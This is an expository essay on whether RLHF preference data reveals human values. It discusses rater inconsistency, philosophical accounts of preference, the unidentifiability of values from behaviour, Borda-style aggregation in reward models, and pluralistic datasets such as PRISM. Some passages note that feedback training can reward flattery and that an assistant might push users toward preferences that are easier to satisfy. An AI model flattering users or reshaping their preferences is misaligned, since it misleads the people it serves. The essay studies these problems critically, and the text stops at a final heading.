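A simpler explanation for inconsistency is that raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks. Keswani and colleagues also found unstable answers after excluding everyone who failed a check. But a few checks can't rule out tiredness or brief lapses, especially when each session contains 60 choices.

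### Signs of a genuine preference

Ghafouri and colleagues propose that a genuine preference should be stable over time and across changes of wording, predict what the person does, and fit with the person's related attitudes. Developers could test stability by showing raters some items twice. By the paper's estimate, repeating 5% of a 10,000-rating job would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

People's general wishes for chatbots may be more stable than their scores for single replies. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own descriptions of an ideal chatbot, written roughly two years earlier, and 92% agreed that the description still reflected their preferences. But Wu's experiment suggests that people readily endorse a text once someone tells them it is theirs. Nearly half the participants also edited their descriptions, mostly in small ways.

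To test whether wording affects raters' choices, a developer could ask some raters which café reply is "more helpful" and others which one better "assists the user". If the two groups picked different replies, their choices would depend partly on the wording. This test works only if the two phrases mean the same thing, and the PluriHarms comparisons were weak on this point.

The link between stated preferences and behaviour is the hardest to establish. In *PRISM-X*, the chatbot people said they preferred was the one they messaged first or wrote to most only 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. But people may write more to a chatbot because it keeps misunderstanding them. It would be more informative to see which chatbot they went back to for advice when their own savings were at stake.

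Requiring stable preferences is also awkward for anyone who defines values by reflection, as Irving and Askell do, because reflection can change people's preferences. Over several sessions, some of Keswani's participants came to rely more on the feature of the patients that mattered most to them. The researchers couldn't tell from the choices alone whether these participants were tired and looking for a shortcut or were working out what they believed. If they were working out their beliefs, their later answers would be the better guide to their values, and a developer who discarded inconsistent raters would lose those answers.

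## Can values be worked out from choices between replies?

Suppose a rater compares the frank and the flattering café replies on ten different days and picks the flattering one every time. Her preference is stable. But she also tells her friends the truth about their plans and would say, after thinking about it, that honesty matters more to her than pleasantness. A researcher who concluded from her clicks that she cares little about honesty would be wrong.

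Another rater might make the same ten picks because she thinks strangers about to take a risk deserve encouragement. Her picks do express a value. To tell the two raters apart, a researcher needs a clear idea of what a value is and a way to work out from their choices what produced them.

### Six things a chatbot could follow

People often use "values" loosely for whatever an AI system ought to follow. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six possibilities. They come apart when the café owner asks a chatbot for feedback on the plan:

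| Goal | The system does what… | With the café plan, it might… |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the user tells it to do | comment on the spelling, which is feedback of a sort |
| Expressed intentions | the user means | assess whether the café could work |
| Revealed preferences | the user's behaviour suggests they prefer | praise the plan, because the user keeps returning to chatbots that praise |
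| Informed (or "ideal") preferences | the user would want if rational and informed | say that the customer estimate is too high |
| Interests | is objectively best for the user | try to protect the user's savings, even from a risk they would gladly take |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that | tell the truth and leave the decision to the user |

Preference data is closest to revealed preferences, though Gabriel mainly means preferences shown in behaviour rather than in stated opinions, and a rater's click is partly both. Gabriel objects that people want things that harm them, for example through addiction or ignorance of the consequences. They also have preferences about how other people live, some of them malicious. People adapt to what they can get, so someone who has had few opportunities may want less than they deserve. Choices also give little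 evidence of what people prefer in situations they rarely meet, such as emergencies. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

Informed preferences fix some of this. A café owner who knew how few people walk down the street might well want the frank reply. But to find informed preferences, a researcher has to correct the ones people have, and the data doesn't show how. Gabriel also points out, following David Hume, that a fully informed person who reasons perfectly could still want to hurt themselves or others. Serving people's interests instead deals better with self-harm, but it can conflict with morality, since stealing is sometimes in a person's interest.

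Gabriel favours values, which he roughly defines as facts about what is good or bad and what people ought to promote. Because philosophers disagree about whether such facts exist, he says that in practice an AI system would follow people's beliefs about value. He also argues that no amount of data about human behaviour can settle what a system ought to do, because people could be mistaken. Someone could accept that and still hope to learn what people *do* value, even if they are mistaken, and the 2019 claim requires only this.

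*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) finds Gabriel's definition too vague to use. Drawing on the philosopher Charles Taylor, it defines values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". A rater who picks short replies so that she can go home sooner is using a criterion, but only as a means to something else. If she picks frank replies because she thinks people deserve the truth, she is applying a value. On this definition, a researcher who wants to know a rater's values has to find the criterion behind the choice.

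### One choice, several motives

Economists have often derived a person's preferences directly from their choices. In "Rational Fools" (1977), the economist Amartya Sen objected that they also expected the resulting preference ranking to represent the person's interests, welfare and idea of what should be done. He asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" (reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

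According to Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, Sen's argument depends on distinguishing self-interest, sympathy and commitment. A rater could choose the frank café reply out of self-interest if she hopes to open a café and wants to learn from it. She could choose it out of sympathy, because the thought of the owner losing everything upsets her. Or she could choose it out of commitment to honesty, even though she would have enjoyed the flattering reply more. A choice often has several motives. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes Sen's remark that a choice may be a compromise in which personal welfare is only one consideration.

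Choices also depend on beliefs. The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives the example of Romeo, who kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. If choices defined preferences, Romeo would prefer death to a life with Juliet. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism*, argues that economists can't define preferences by choice or by expected advantage. He treats a preference as a comparison that includes everything the person thinks relevant and leads to a choice only in combination with beliefs. He defended this account against several critics in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024).

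The rater who values honesty but picks flattery could therefore have several reasons. She may give in to the pleasure of reading it, like a smoker who wants to quit but lights another cigarette, in which case her preference conflicts with her values. Or she may believe that the owner has already signed the lease, so frankness would only hurt. Her choice then reflects that belief and is weak evidence of how much she values honesty.

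Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, mention a minority of economists who think preferences are prohibitively difficult to measure, partly because people have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker, for example, may prefer to have a cigarette but wish she didn't want one. Ordinary preference data records which reply a rater prefers, but not whether she is glad to prefer it.

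### Preferences as evidence

Because preferences and welfare can differ, some philosophers defend preference data more modestly, as possible evidence of welfare. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, accept that people can prefer what is worse for them because they have false beliefs or care about someone else. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, argues that satisfying even informed and rational preferences isn't the same thing as well-being, though *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* takes the opposite view.

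*Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* sets out conditions under which Hausman thinks preferences can serve as evidence of well-being. For example, people must have true beliefs about their options and be competent judges of what is good for them. Raters often have false beliefs about the replies, for instance when a confident tone hides factual errors, as Hosking and colleagues found. Raters are also usually judging what would be good for a stranger. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that the evidence view doesn't yet fully solve the problem, since its defenders still have to show that preferences are reliable enough.

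The evidence view may work better for values than for welfare. If a rater picks the frank reply out of concern for the owner, her choice is weak evidence about her own welfare but good evidence of what she cares about. So unselfish preferences, which Hausman and McPherson count as a difficulty, are useful for studying values, though false beliefs remain a problem for studying either values or welfare.

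### The case against preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that most alignment research relies on some combination of four assumptions:

1. People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, and a single number for each option can represent those preferences.
2. A rational agent maximises expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and researchers should design AI systems by this standard.
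3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
4. An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

Premise 1 matters most for inferring values from choices. The standard models, including the Bradley–Terry formula, allow for random mistakes, but many human mistakes are systematic. For example, people give more weight to losses than to gains.

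Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that one number can represent what people prefer. They imagine someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. That person may think neither option is better without thinking them equally good. If the options were equally good, a small improvement, such as an extra $10 a month in the richer country, would settle the choice, but here it wouldn't. A reward model has to give each option a number, so it can't represent the difference between such a dilemma and a tie. Lambert and colleagues list the belief that "Any and all preferences and goals can be quantified and measured" among the assumptions that feedback training inherited from earlier fields.

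Even a complete ranking of replies doesn't show why the rater ranked them that way. Philosophers call "better" a thin concept, because calling an option better barely describes it. "Honest" and "helpful" are thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. If researchers know only that a rater ranked a frank reply above a flattering one, they can't predict her choice when the frank reply is also rude.

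Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose modelling a decision in three stages, which they call "Evaluate, Commensurate, then Decide". A rater might first judge the café replies separately for honesty, which favours the frank one, and kindness, which favours the flattering one. She then weighs the two values against each other, if she can, and finally clicks on a reply, which is the only stage that preference data records.

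Premise 2 concerns what counts as rational. Its defenders argue that an agent with the wrong kind of preferences could accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an agent can leave some options unranked and still avoid such losses, as long as it never accepts something worse than an offer it has already turned down. So a rater who can't rank two replies may not be making a mistake that a developer should correct. The theory also covers only how people should pursue what they want, not whether those things are worth wanting.

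Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute premise 3 because preferences change as people learn, reflect, adapt to hardship or deliberately take up a new way of life. A system that followed someone's present preferences might also push that person toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. They suggest that a general-purpose assistant should instead follow an ideal of good assistance. Such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what the user wants, leave hard choices to the user and respect other people. They reject premise 4 partly because people's preferences conflict and partly because individual preferences may be a poor guide to what society would find acceptable.

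Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people who rate chatbot replies usually don't report their own preferences. Developers ask them which reply is more helpful, less harmful or better at following the instructions. The researchers call the answers "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements. Similarly, a judge at a dog show can name the best poodle without wanting to own it. On this view, preferences "merely serve as data" from which a machine learns the standards for a role.

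This is also a good defence of feedback training. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept it for narrow tasks where people readily trade one value against another, such as planning a trip or buying groceries. Standards for a good assistant also involve values, because a person who thinks an assistant should be frank presumably cares about honesty to some extent. But a rater's verdicts may not reveal how much honesty matters in her life, just as the dog-show judge's verdicts don't reveal how much dogs matter to her.

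### Two unknowns behind every choice

To infer values from preferences, a researcher must work backwards from what people choose to what they were trying to achieve. Whether this is possible depends on identifiability, meaning whether unlimited data of a given kind could single out one answer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't single out one answer when the person may make mistakes of any kind.

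They describe a person with two hidden parts. The reward function, $R$, states how much the person wants each possible action in each situation. The planner, $p$, turns those wants into actions and includes every bias and mistake. Together they produce the person's behaviour, $b$:

$$b = p(R)$$

A researcher sees only the person's behaviour, $b$. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the researcher already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, any reward function fits, because some planner would turn it into the observed behaviour. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces $b$.

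For example, each of these accounts fits everything a person ever does:

- She wants nothing, and her planner simply makes her act as she does.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and she never makes a mistake.
- She wants to do anything else, and she fails every time.

The problem already exists in the formula from which reward models learn. To allow for raters who are more or less reliable, researchers can add a number $k$ to it:

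$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k\,(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Raters nearly always pick the reply they value more when $k$ is large, and pick at random when it is zero. Suppose they choose the frank reply over the flattering one 73% of the time. This fits a $k$ of 1 and a reward gap of 1 in favour of frankness. It fits equally well with a $k$ of −1 and a gap of 1 in favour of flattery, which would mean that raters value flattery but tend to choose against their own values. Developers rule this out by fixing $k$ at 1, a sensible assumption that no number of comparisons could establish.

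### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. It seems bound to help here, since a person who always does the opposite of what she wants sounds like a complicated idea. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it out. Their argument has four steps:

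1. Any account that fits must contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself.
2. A program can build each of the three strange accounts above from that description with a few extra instructions, so all three are close to the shortest possible length.
3. Reversing both the wants and the planner of a sensible account takes only a few more instructions, so the reversed version is about as simple as the original.
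4. A sensible account has to specify which choices were mistakes and how serious they were, so it is probably longer than the strange ones.

The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the fourth but don't prove it. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's wants would have to state how strong this effect was, and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Behaviour alone doesn't show how much of an offer came from the bias and how much from a taste for chocolate.

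If a machine acted on its guess about what people want, the consequences could be serious. Whatever it did, its shortfall would be at least half the worst possible for some possible set of human wants.

Yet people work out what others want all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions. For example, someone who sees a driver slide on ice into a lamp post doesn't conclude that the driver wanted to hit it. These assumptions vary, though. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles.

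### Why did the rater pick the longer reply?

Most ambiguity in preference data is less extreme. A rater might pick the longer of two replies 80% of the time, a much stronger tendency than Singhal and colleagues found. She may love detail. She may want accuracy but have no time to check facts, so she treats length as a sign of careful work. Or she may want to finish quickly and choose by length because she can judge it at a glance.

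In ordinary comparisons, where longer replies tend to contain more detail and nothing marks the errors, all three explanations predict the same 80%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with $k$ at 1, they all give the longer reply a reward advantage of 1.39. A chatbot trained on her choices would learn to write at length, which would please her only if she loves detail. The explanations make different predictions about comparisons like these:

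| New comparison | She loves detail | She wants accuracy | She wants to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The longer reply repeats itself and the shorter one has more detail | Shorter | Longer | Longer |
| The page marks a factual error in the longer reply | Longer | Shorter | Longer |
| The page has already selected the shorter reply, so accepting it saves time | Longer | Longer | Shorter |

Suppose the three explanations start out equally likely. After 10,000 ordinary comparisons they are still equally likely, because each predicted every result equally well. Now the researcher gives the rater ten comparisons in which the page marks an error in the longer reply, and she picks the shorter one eight times. If she wants accuracy and follows her criterion 80% of the time, a given sequence of eight shorter picks and two longer ones has a probability of $0.8^8 \times 0.2^2$. Under either of the other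 explanations the probability is $0.2^8 \times 0.8^2$. The ratio is

$$\frac{0.8^8 \times 0.2^2}{0.2^8 \times 0.8^2} = \left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^6 = 4096$$

so the probability that she wants accuracy rises from one third to 4096/4098, or about 99.95%. Ten well-chosen comparisons have done what 10,000 ordinary ones couldn't.

But the calculation covers only three explanations. A fourth, which predicts the same eight picks, is that she loves detail but finds error marks unpleasant and avoids whatever they are attached to. The researcher could test this by marking something harmless, such as an unusual spelling, but someone could then think of a fifth. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this search for explanations never has to end. In practice, a researcher stops when the remaining explanations seem far-fetched, and that judgement is a normative assumption.

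### What raters believe about the machine

Raters' beliefs about the system they are training can also affect their choices. Two raters who care equally about a café owner's savings might prefer different replies. One who thinks chatbots often get figures wrong might prefer a reply that sends the owner to an accountant, while one who trusts the chatbot might prefer a detailed forecast.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested this idea with videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair showed a faster style with less room for error, and the other a slower, more careful one. The researchers told participants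 that their choices would help improve the car.

People who had seen the crash favoured careful driving more than people who had seen the car drive well. The difference was statistically significant but small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis covered only answers given with extreme confidence, from the 46 people in each group who remained after attention checks. The experiment is not direct evidence about chatbots. Still, the researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the different choices probably came from different beliefs about the car rather than different views about safety.

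Dandekar and colleagues also simulated how a rater's mistaken beliefs about a program affect its training. The program had to reach a goal on a grid without falling off a cliff, and in some versions it moved at random part of the time. When it never moved at random, preferences from a simulated rater who knew this led to an average score of 7.92, compared with 3.47 for a rater who thought half its moves were random. When half the moves really were random, the program scored lower with a rater who expected no random moves (−8.45) than with one who knew the truth (−7.36), because it learned to walk too close to the cliff. With 10% random moves, though, the program scored higher with the rater who expected none than with the one who knew the truth.

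The researchers recommend telling raters about a system's limitations. A researcher who wants to infer values from raters' choices would also need to ask what the raters thought the system could do. Otherwise, the researcher could easily mistake distrust of the system for general caution.

### How much does a machine need to learn?

Whether these ambiguities matter depends on how the machine is meant to use the values it infers. Paul Christiano's Arbital essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes two ends of a range. An ambitious system learns a person's preferences about very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing their goals after they die. If humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. A narrow system learns what the person is trying to do now, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone.

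Ambitious learning has to answer questions on which people are unsure or contradict themselves, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's. It must also extend those answers to unfamiliar matters such as future technologies. Christiano doubts that there is a single fact about "what I want" in many of these cases, and thinks it is unclear how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power. In narrow learning, the system only has to do about as well as a human helper where a person's preferences are inconsistent or incomplete.

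Christiano himself raises an objection to the narrow approach. A very capable machine could make far better long-term plans than any human could, and helping with short-term aims might not be enough to guide those plans. But he thinks narrow learning would achieve more than it first appears. A machine could learn that people want to stay in control of their AI systems, and it could keep asking people questions as circumstances changed. People with good assistants could also make more sophisticated plans of their own.

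He adds that a machine could learn enough about people to help them deliberate well, without knowing what they would conclude. This is close to Irving and Askell's definition of values by reflection. The approach depends on people wanting to deliberate well, though, and a person who likes flattery may also like advisers who agree with them.

Developers mostly use feedback training for narrow purposes. A reward model that ranks café replies sensibly can be useful even if it doesn't explain why raters care about frankness. OpenAI's 2019 claim requires more than that, though much less than a machine that could rebuild civilisation. Anyone who wants to know how people weigh honesty against kindness in general has to consider the reasons behind people's choices.

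### Would modest assumptions be enough?

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think their result makes the inference hopeless. They proved only that researchers need some assumptions, and they hoped that a few modest ones about wants and mistakes would let researchers learn the rest from data. The assumption that people usually choose what they value more already rules out the reversed raters, but it doesn't distinguish a love of detail from a habit of trusting long replies. And if researchers assume that every mistake is random, they will interpret a repeated mistake as a preference.

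Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more informative assumption, resource rationality, under which people make good use of limited time, attention and memory, so many of their apparent mistakes are reasonable shortcuts. The rater who wants accuracy uses length as a clue because checking every fact would take too long. She should rely on length less if the page made checking easy. Researchers could also give more weight to choices that people made after longer thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say this approach *may* avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

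Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar idea. They accepted that it could in theory explain many biases as sensible uses of limited thinking in the environments where humans evolved, but they thought this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. This objection applies less to studies of present-day raters, whose time limits researchers can measure and change.

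Irving and Askell's doubt that each person has a perfectly rational self inside applies here. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* raises the same objection to economists who try to find people's true preferences by removing the errors from their choices. If the doubt is justified, the café rater may have no hidden ranking of honesty and kindness for a researcher to uncover.

Other kinds of evidence would help more than more clicks. A researcher could record how long the rater took, ask for her reasons, and show her a fact she missed to see whether she changes her mind. The proof still applies in principle, because speaking and hesitating are also behaviour, and a sufficiently strange planner could account for all of it. But an explanation that fits her choice, her reasons and her response to new facts is much less likely to be wrong than one that fits only her choice.

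The researcher could tell the rater who picked flattery ten times that the owner hasn't signed a lease and would be risking all their savings. If she then switches to the frank reply, her earlier choices probably depended on what she believed about the owner. If she still picks flattery but says she wishes she hadn't, Irving and Askell's definition supports giving more weight to her regret than to her choice. Giving regret more weight is a normative assumption, but many people would accept it.

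## Whose values does a model learn when people disagree?

Two raters can have clear reasons for their choices and still disagree. A standard reward model takes the message and the reply as input, but not the rater's identity, so it gives each reply a single score even if half the raters love it and half hate it.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or sometimes the instructions. In Anthropic's early data, some raters looked for the more helpful reply and others for the more harmless one. When a reward model is trained on all these choices, its input doesn't show which criterion each rater used.

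Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when the reasons for disagreement are hidden, standard training ranks replies by their average win rate against the alternatives. This is a voting rule called the Borda count.

### How the average win rate picks a winner

Suppose raters compare three replies to the café owner. Reply A says bluntly that the plan won't work, reply B gives the same warning gently, and reply C flatters. 60% of raters rank the replies A, B, C. The other 40% find the blunt reply cruel and rank them B, C, A.

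| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blunt) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (gentle) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (flattering) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Reply A beats each of the others with 60% of raters, but B has the highest average, so the reward model puts B first. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof of the general result, which runs roughly as follows:

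1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, any set of rewards predicts an average win rate for each reply.
2. If the predicted average for B is below the observed 70%, raising B's reward improves the fit. Training therefore stops only when every reply's predicted average matches its observed one.
3. A higher reward always means a higher predicted average, so the replies end up in the order of their observed averages.

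Fitting the formula to the table gives B a reward about 0.31 higher than A's. That gap predicts that 58% of raters would choose B over A, but only 40% do. Anyone who treated the reward model as a description of the raters would wrongly conclude that most of them prefer gentleness to bluntness. Training the chatbot with a weak penalty for drifting would magnify the error.

### One rule among several

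Halpern and colleagues note that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair of replies before fitting the reward model. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. A wins two, B one and C none, so this data-cleaning step changes the winner to A, although the raters are the same.

There is a good case for B, because no rater puts it last, while 40% put A last. The Borda count tends to favour widely acceptable replies. It did best among the standard voting rules in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), which compared ways of choosing statements that people with different views could accept. Critics object that it favours bland replies. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank colours and red wins under the Borda count, even though three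 of them like blue best. The paper calls this result counterintuitive.

The winner also depends on which replies the raters see. Without the flattering reply, which nobody ranks first, the blunt reply (A) beats B by 60% to 40%. Near-copies, which language models often produce, can also change the winner. If the raters saw four versions of the blunt reply and had no preference among them, each version would average 54% and B would average 52%, so the blunt reply would win. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies that closely resemble others, but a developer still has to decide what counts as close.

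Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like bluntness pretended to prefer flattery to the gentle reply, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. The data would then show that most raters prefer flattery to the gentle reply, when all of them actually prefer the gentle reply.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give every reply any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the Borda count at least ranks one reply above another when everyone prefers it. Real reward models use the same internal settings to score every reply, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple model of this type can fail to do even this. However, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that training does respect majorities if a single rater labels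 each comparison. The Borda result therefore describes what training tends to do, but won't hold exactly for every chatbot.

### Caring a little and caring a lot

Win rates measure how many raters prefer a reply, but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a scheme for low-income students. Suppose omitting the grant is worth 1 point to each of 80 richer students, and mentioning it is worth 50 points to each of 20 poorer ones. Mentioning the grant does more good in total, 1,000 points against 80, but loses the comparison by 80% to 20%.

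Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always identify, from comparisons alone, which reply has the highest average value to people, because people can make the same choices with very different strengths of feeling. They add that giving extra weight to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) puts a limit on the loss. Suppose each rater values every reply somewhere between 0 and 1 and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with $k$ measuring how reliably they pick the reply they value more. Then the best reply is worth, on average, at most

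$$\left(\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}\right)^2$$

times as much as the Borda winner. With $k$ at 1 this is 1.17, so little is lost. With $k$ at 5 it is 6.4. Oddly, the guarantee is better when raters make more mistakes. People make fewer mistakes when they care more, so the error rate carries some information about strength of feeling, and raters who never err reveal nothing about it. These are worst cases, and theorists disagree about how serious the problem is. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a paper by Oko and colleagues whose title calls feedback training "a decent utilitarian aligner".

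### Who was asked, and about what

Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM to show how much the choice of raters matters. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, including British and American samples roughly matched to the census. Participants completed a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted a chatbot to behave. They then had up to six conversations with chatbots: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. Unlike InstructGPT's raters, the participants had no guidelines on what made a reply good.

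In the survey, most people agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were much more divided on whether it mattered that a chatbot reflected their own values, which scored 54 on average.

The models' ranking varied with the participants and the type of conversation. Compared with the overall ranking, Llama-7B fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral-7B rose seven among those in Africa. Zephyr-7B did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

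Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting small groups choose one model for everyone. When only men chose, other people tended to be less satisfied with the chosen model. A group of 100 white Americans seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than a representative group of 100 did, but non-white participants were worse off. Even the most popular model in the American sample was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside others.

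These results show that the choice of raters matters, but they don't prove that people in different regions have different values. People in different regions also talked about different things. Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. Even random samples of 100 people reshuffled the top ten models. Better evidence comes from cases where people asked nearly the same question, such as the seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that differences between people persisted in such cases.

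### When every reply has the same outlook

Recruiting varied raters doesn't help much if the replies they compare are all alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, raters can't show which kind they prefer by choosing among them.

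The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. People chose among four replies to everyday requests. The researchers wrote or edited three of the replies, two to express opposite values and one to balance them. The fourth was a standard reply from a Llama model. Most of the replies varied along one of two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

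In every country, people's choices varied widely on both scales, one running from traditional to secular and the other from security to self-expression. When 21 models wrote in English, almost all their replies were secular and favoured self-expression, but only 41% of people had scores in that range. When four replies were sampled in the usual way, the set included a traditional reply on average only 15% of the time, and one favouring security 30% of the time.

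The 41% probably overstates the mismatch, because the main analysis left out every case in which someone chose the standard Llama reply. Each person's position on a scale was also based on perhaps seven choices, so people with identical values would have differed somewhat by chance. Neither problem affects the finding about the sets of replies, which is more important for preference data.

To fix this, the researchers asked one model to write four replies "that represent diverse values", which raised the shares to 60% and 53%. They then tested whether training could steer a model towards a chosen value. Models trained on ordinary replies expressed the value little better than the originals did, but those trained on the varied replies won about 70–90% of comparisons. An AI judge, rather than people, chose the training replies and scored the results, so the test shows what a model could learn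 from the data, not how satisfied real people would be.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect Community Alignment, the largest open collection of its kind in several languages. Their comparison with earlier collections shows how much more of the disagreement it records:

| | Anthropic's early data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
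| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Shows which choices came from the same rater | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Collecting choices from ten raters per prompt, rather than one, lets a researcher see whether and how they disagree. Raters also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons.

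### Teaching a model about disagreement

A developer with data like this still has to decide how the chatbot should use it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works and found that researchers often mix up different aims. A chatbot might set out the range of views people hold, answer from a perspective the user specifies, or give each answer as often as people in some population would. A chatbot that does one of these well may not do the others well.

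They also show that a model can predict the overall average correctly while being badly wrong about each group. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer the blunt café reply. A model that swaps the two figures still predicts the overall 50% perfectly.

**Modelling the spread of opinion.** Siththaranjan and colleagues changed the reward model so that it outputs a range of scores for each reply. In one version, the text of the conversations accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when all the comparisons were about helpfulness, and 77% when all were about harmlessness. When the researchers combined the two sets, this fell to 53%. The method had detected a disagreement that nobody had labelled. Judging replies by the low end of their range also made the reward model less likely to favour unsafe ones. But a wide range shows only that raters are divided, not who disagrees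 or why.

A reward model could instead learn from one person's choices, but results so far are modest. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on PRISM users, keeping only comparisons on which AI judges disagreed. Three existing methods predicted people's choices correctly 54–58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling an AI judge a person's age, religion and other details raised its accuracy from 51.7% to 55.0% with the smallest model but made no clear difference with the largest.

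The main obstacle is that each person makes so few choices. In *EXACT* (2026), separate reward models for ten randomly chosen PRISM users, with about 20 comparisons each, scored between 50% and 59%. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported an average gain of 2.31% over earlier methods, and about 3% more from using information from people with similar tastes and scoring each reply several times. Larger models don't reliably help. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a reward model with 7 billion parameters beat a version with 20 billion in all three subject areas. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, since people don't always choose consistently.

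Developers could also openly choose an explicit voting rule. Halpern and colleagues favour considering maximal lotteries, which choose a mixture of replies that no other mixture would beat on average in a majority vote. In the café example, the lottery always picks the blunt reply. But suppose a third of raters rank the replies A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, so no reply beats both of the others. The lottery would give each reply a third of the time, which preserves the disagreement. Nash learning from human feedback trains a chatbot towards this kind of mixture. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of this work isn't yet settled practice.

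Small changes in data collection may help as much as a new algorithm. If each rater makes one comparison and the blunt and gentle replies tie, the raters may not care which they get, or half may strongly prefer the blunt reply and half the gentle one. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to distinguish these two cases.

### Does disagreement defeat the claim?

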